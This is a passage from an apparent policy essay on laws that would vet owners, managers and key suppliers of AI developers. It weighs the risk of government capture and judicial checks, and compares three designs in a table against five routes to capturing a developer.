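The most serious objection to owner vetting is that the government itself might try to capture the developer. The FCC's treatment of ABC shows how officials can turn a fitness review against a company that displeases the president. A president can also influence who runs a critical company without a vetting law. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Under a vetting law, Trump would not have needed to lobby the board if the official who judged fitness answered to him.

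If a cabinet secretary vetted owners, the secretary could decide quickly and would have access to intelligence, but the president would have the most control. An independent commission with members from both parties would be safer, though Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, so fixed terms may not protect commissioners much. State regulators are harder for a president to control, but they lack intelligence on foreign buyers, and different states could make conflicting decisions about the same developer.

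Two federal proposals suggest how to divide power between an agency and the courts. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge. ARI's blueprint would let officials issue an emergency order immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. A vetting law could similarly let the agency suspend an existing owner's votes for three days in an emergency, after which it would have to convince a judge to extend the suspension. For new buyers, the agency could decide first and the buyer could appeal, since delaying a purchase does less damage than removing someone who already runs the company.

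Courts are less help when the government approves a friend who should have failed vetting. The buyer won't appeal, and a competitor who appealed might only want to block a rival, as the airlines did with Virgin America. The law could instead let state attorneys general challenge an approval, but they would need to see the reasons for it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and how the decision-maker answered. The regulator could keep the same record of its own approvals, so that an official who overruled a warning about a buyer would have to do so under his own name.

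### Three designs against the five routes

The table shows how three versions of the law would perform. The first requires approval for new buyers, American or foreign, at the thresholds suggested above. The second adds a continuing fitness test for owners and senior managers, including those already in place. The third also covers suppliers and lenders that a developer depends on heavily. It treats them as controllers if they have a say in the developer's decisions, and otherwise only requires them to give long notice before cutting the developer off.

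| Route to capture | Approval of buyers only | Approval and continuing fitness | Both, plus supplier dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile buyer | The regulator can refuse him before he gets any votes. | It can also remove him later if he lied to win approval. | It can also stop him from using a supply contract to force a sale. |
| Foreign state | The law stops an open purchase of a large stake but may miss a hidden backer. | The regulator gets more chances to find the backer and can act if a friendly state turns hostile. | The law also covers a state-backed lender or supplier with a say in decisions. |
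| Supplier | The law misses a supplier that owns no shares. | It still does, because the supplier is neither an owner nor a manager. | The law covers a supplier with a say in decisions and gives the developer time to replace any other. |
| Founder | The law misses a founder who is already in control. | The regulator can suspend his votes or remove him if it can prove a listed ground. | This adds something only if he also controls an important supplier. |
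| Insiders | The law misses them because they buy nothing. | The regulator can ban a senior manager, but only if someone detects the misuse. | This adds nothing. |

Requiring buyers to get approval would work best against hostile purchases, which are fairly unlikely for now because OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's founders and Musk's votes at SpaceX already make them very difficult. The law would matter most if those defences weakened.

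The continuing test covers more of the people who have power now. It is also the most dangerous addition, because a government that wanted to capture a developer could use it against a founder who refused to cooperate. The second design therefore needs the requirement to convince a judge. If Congress wouldn't include that requirement, the first design would be safer, even though it would exempt every current founder.

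The supplier test would most help a developer with one main source of computing, though it might also deter other suppliers. Congress could start with the notice requirement and add the rest if suppliers began to use their leverage.
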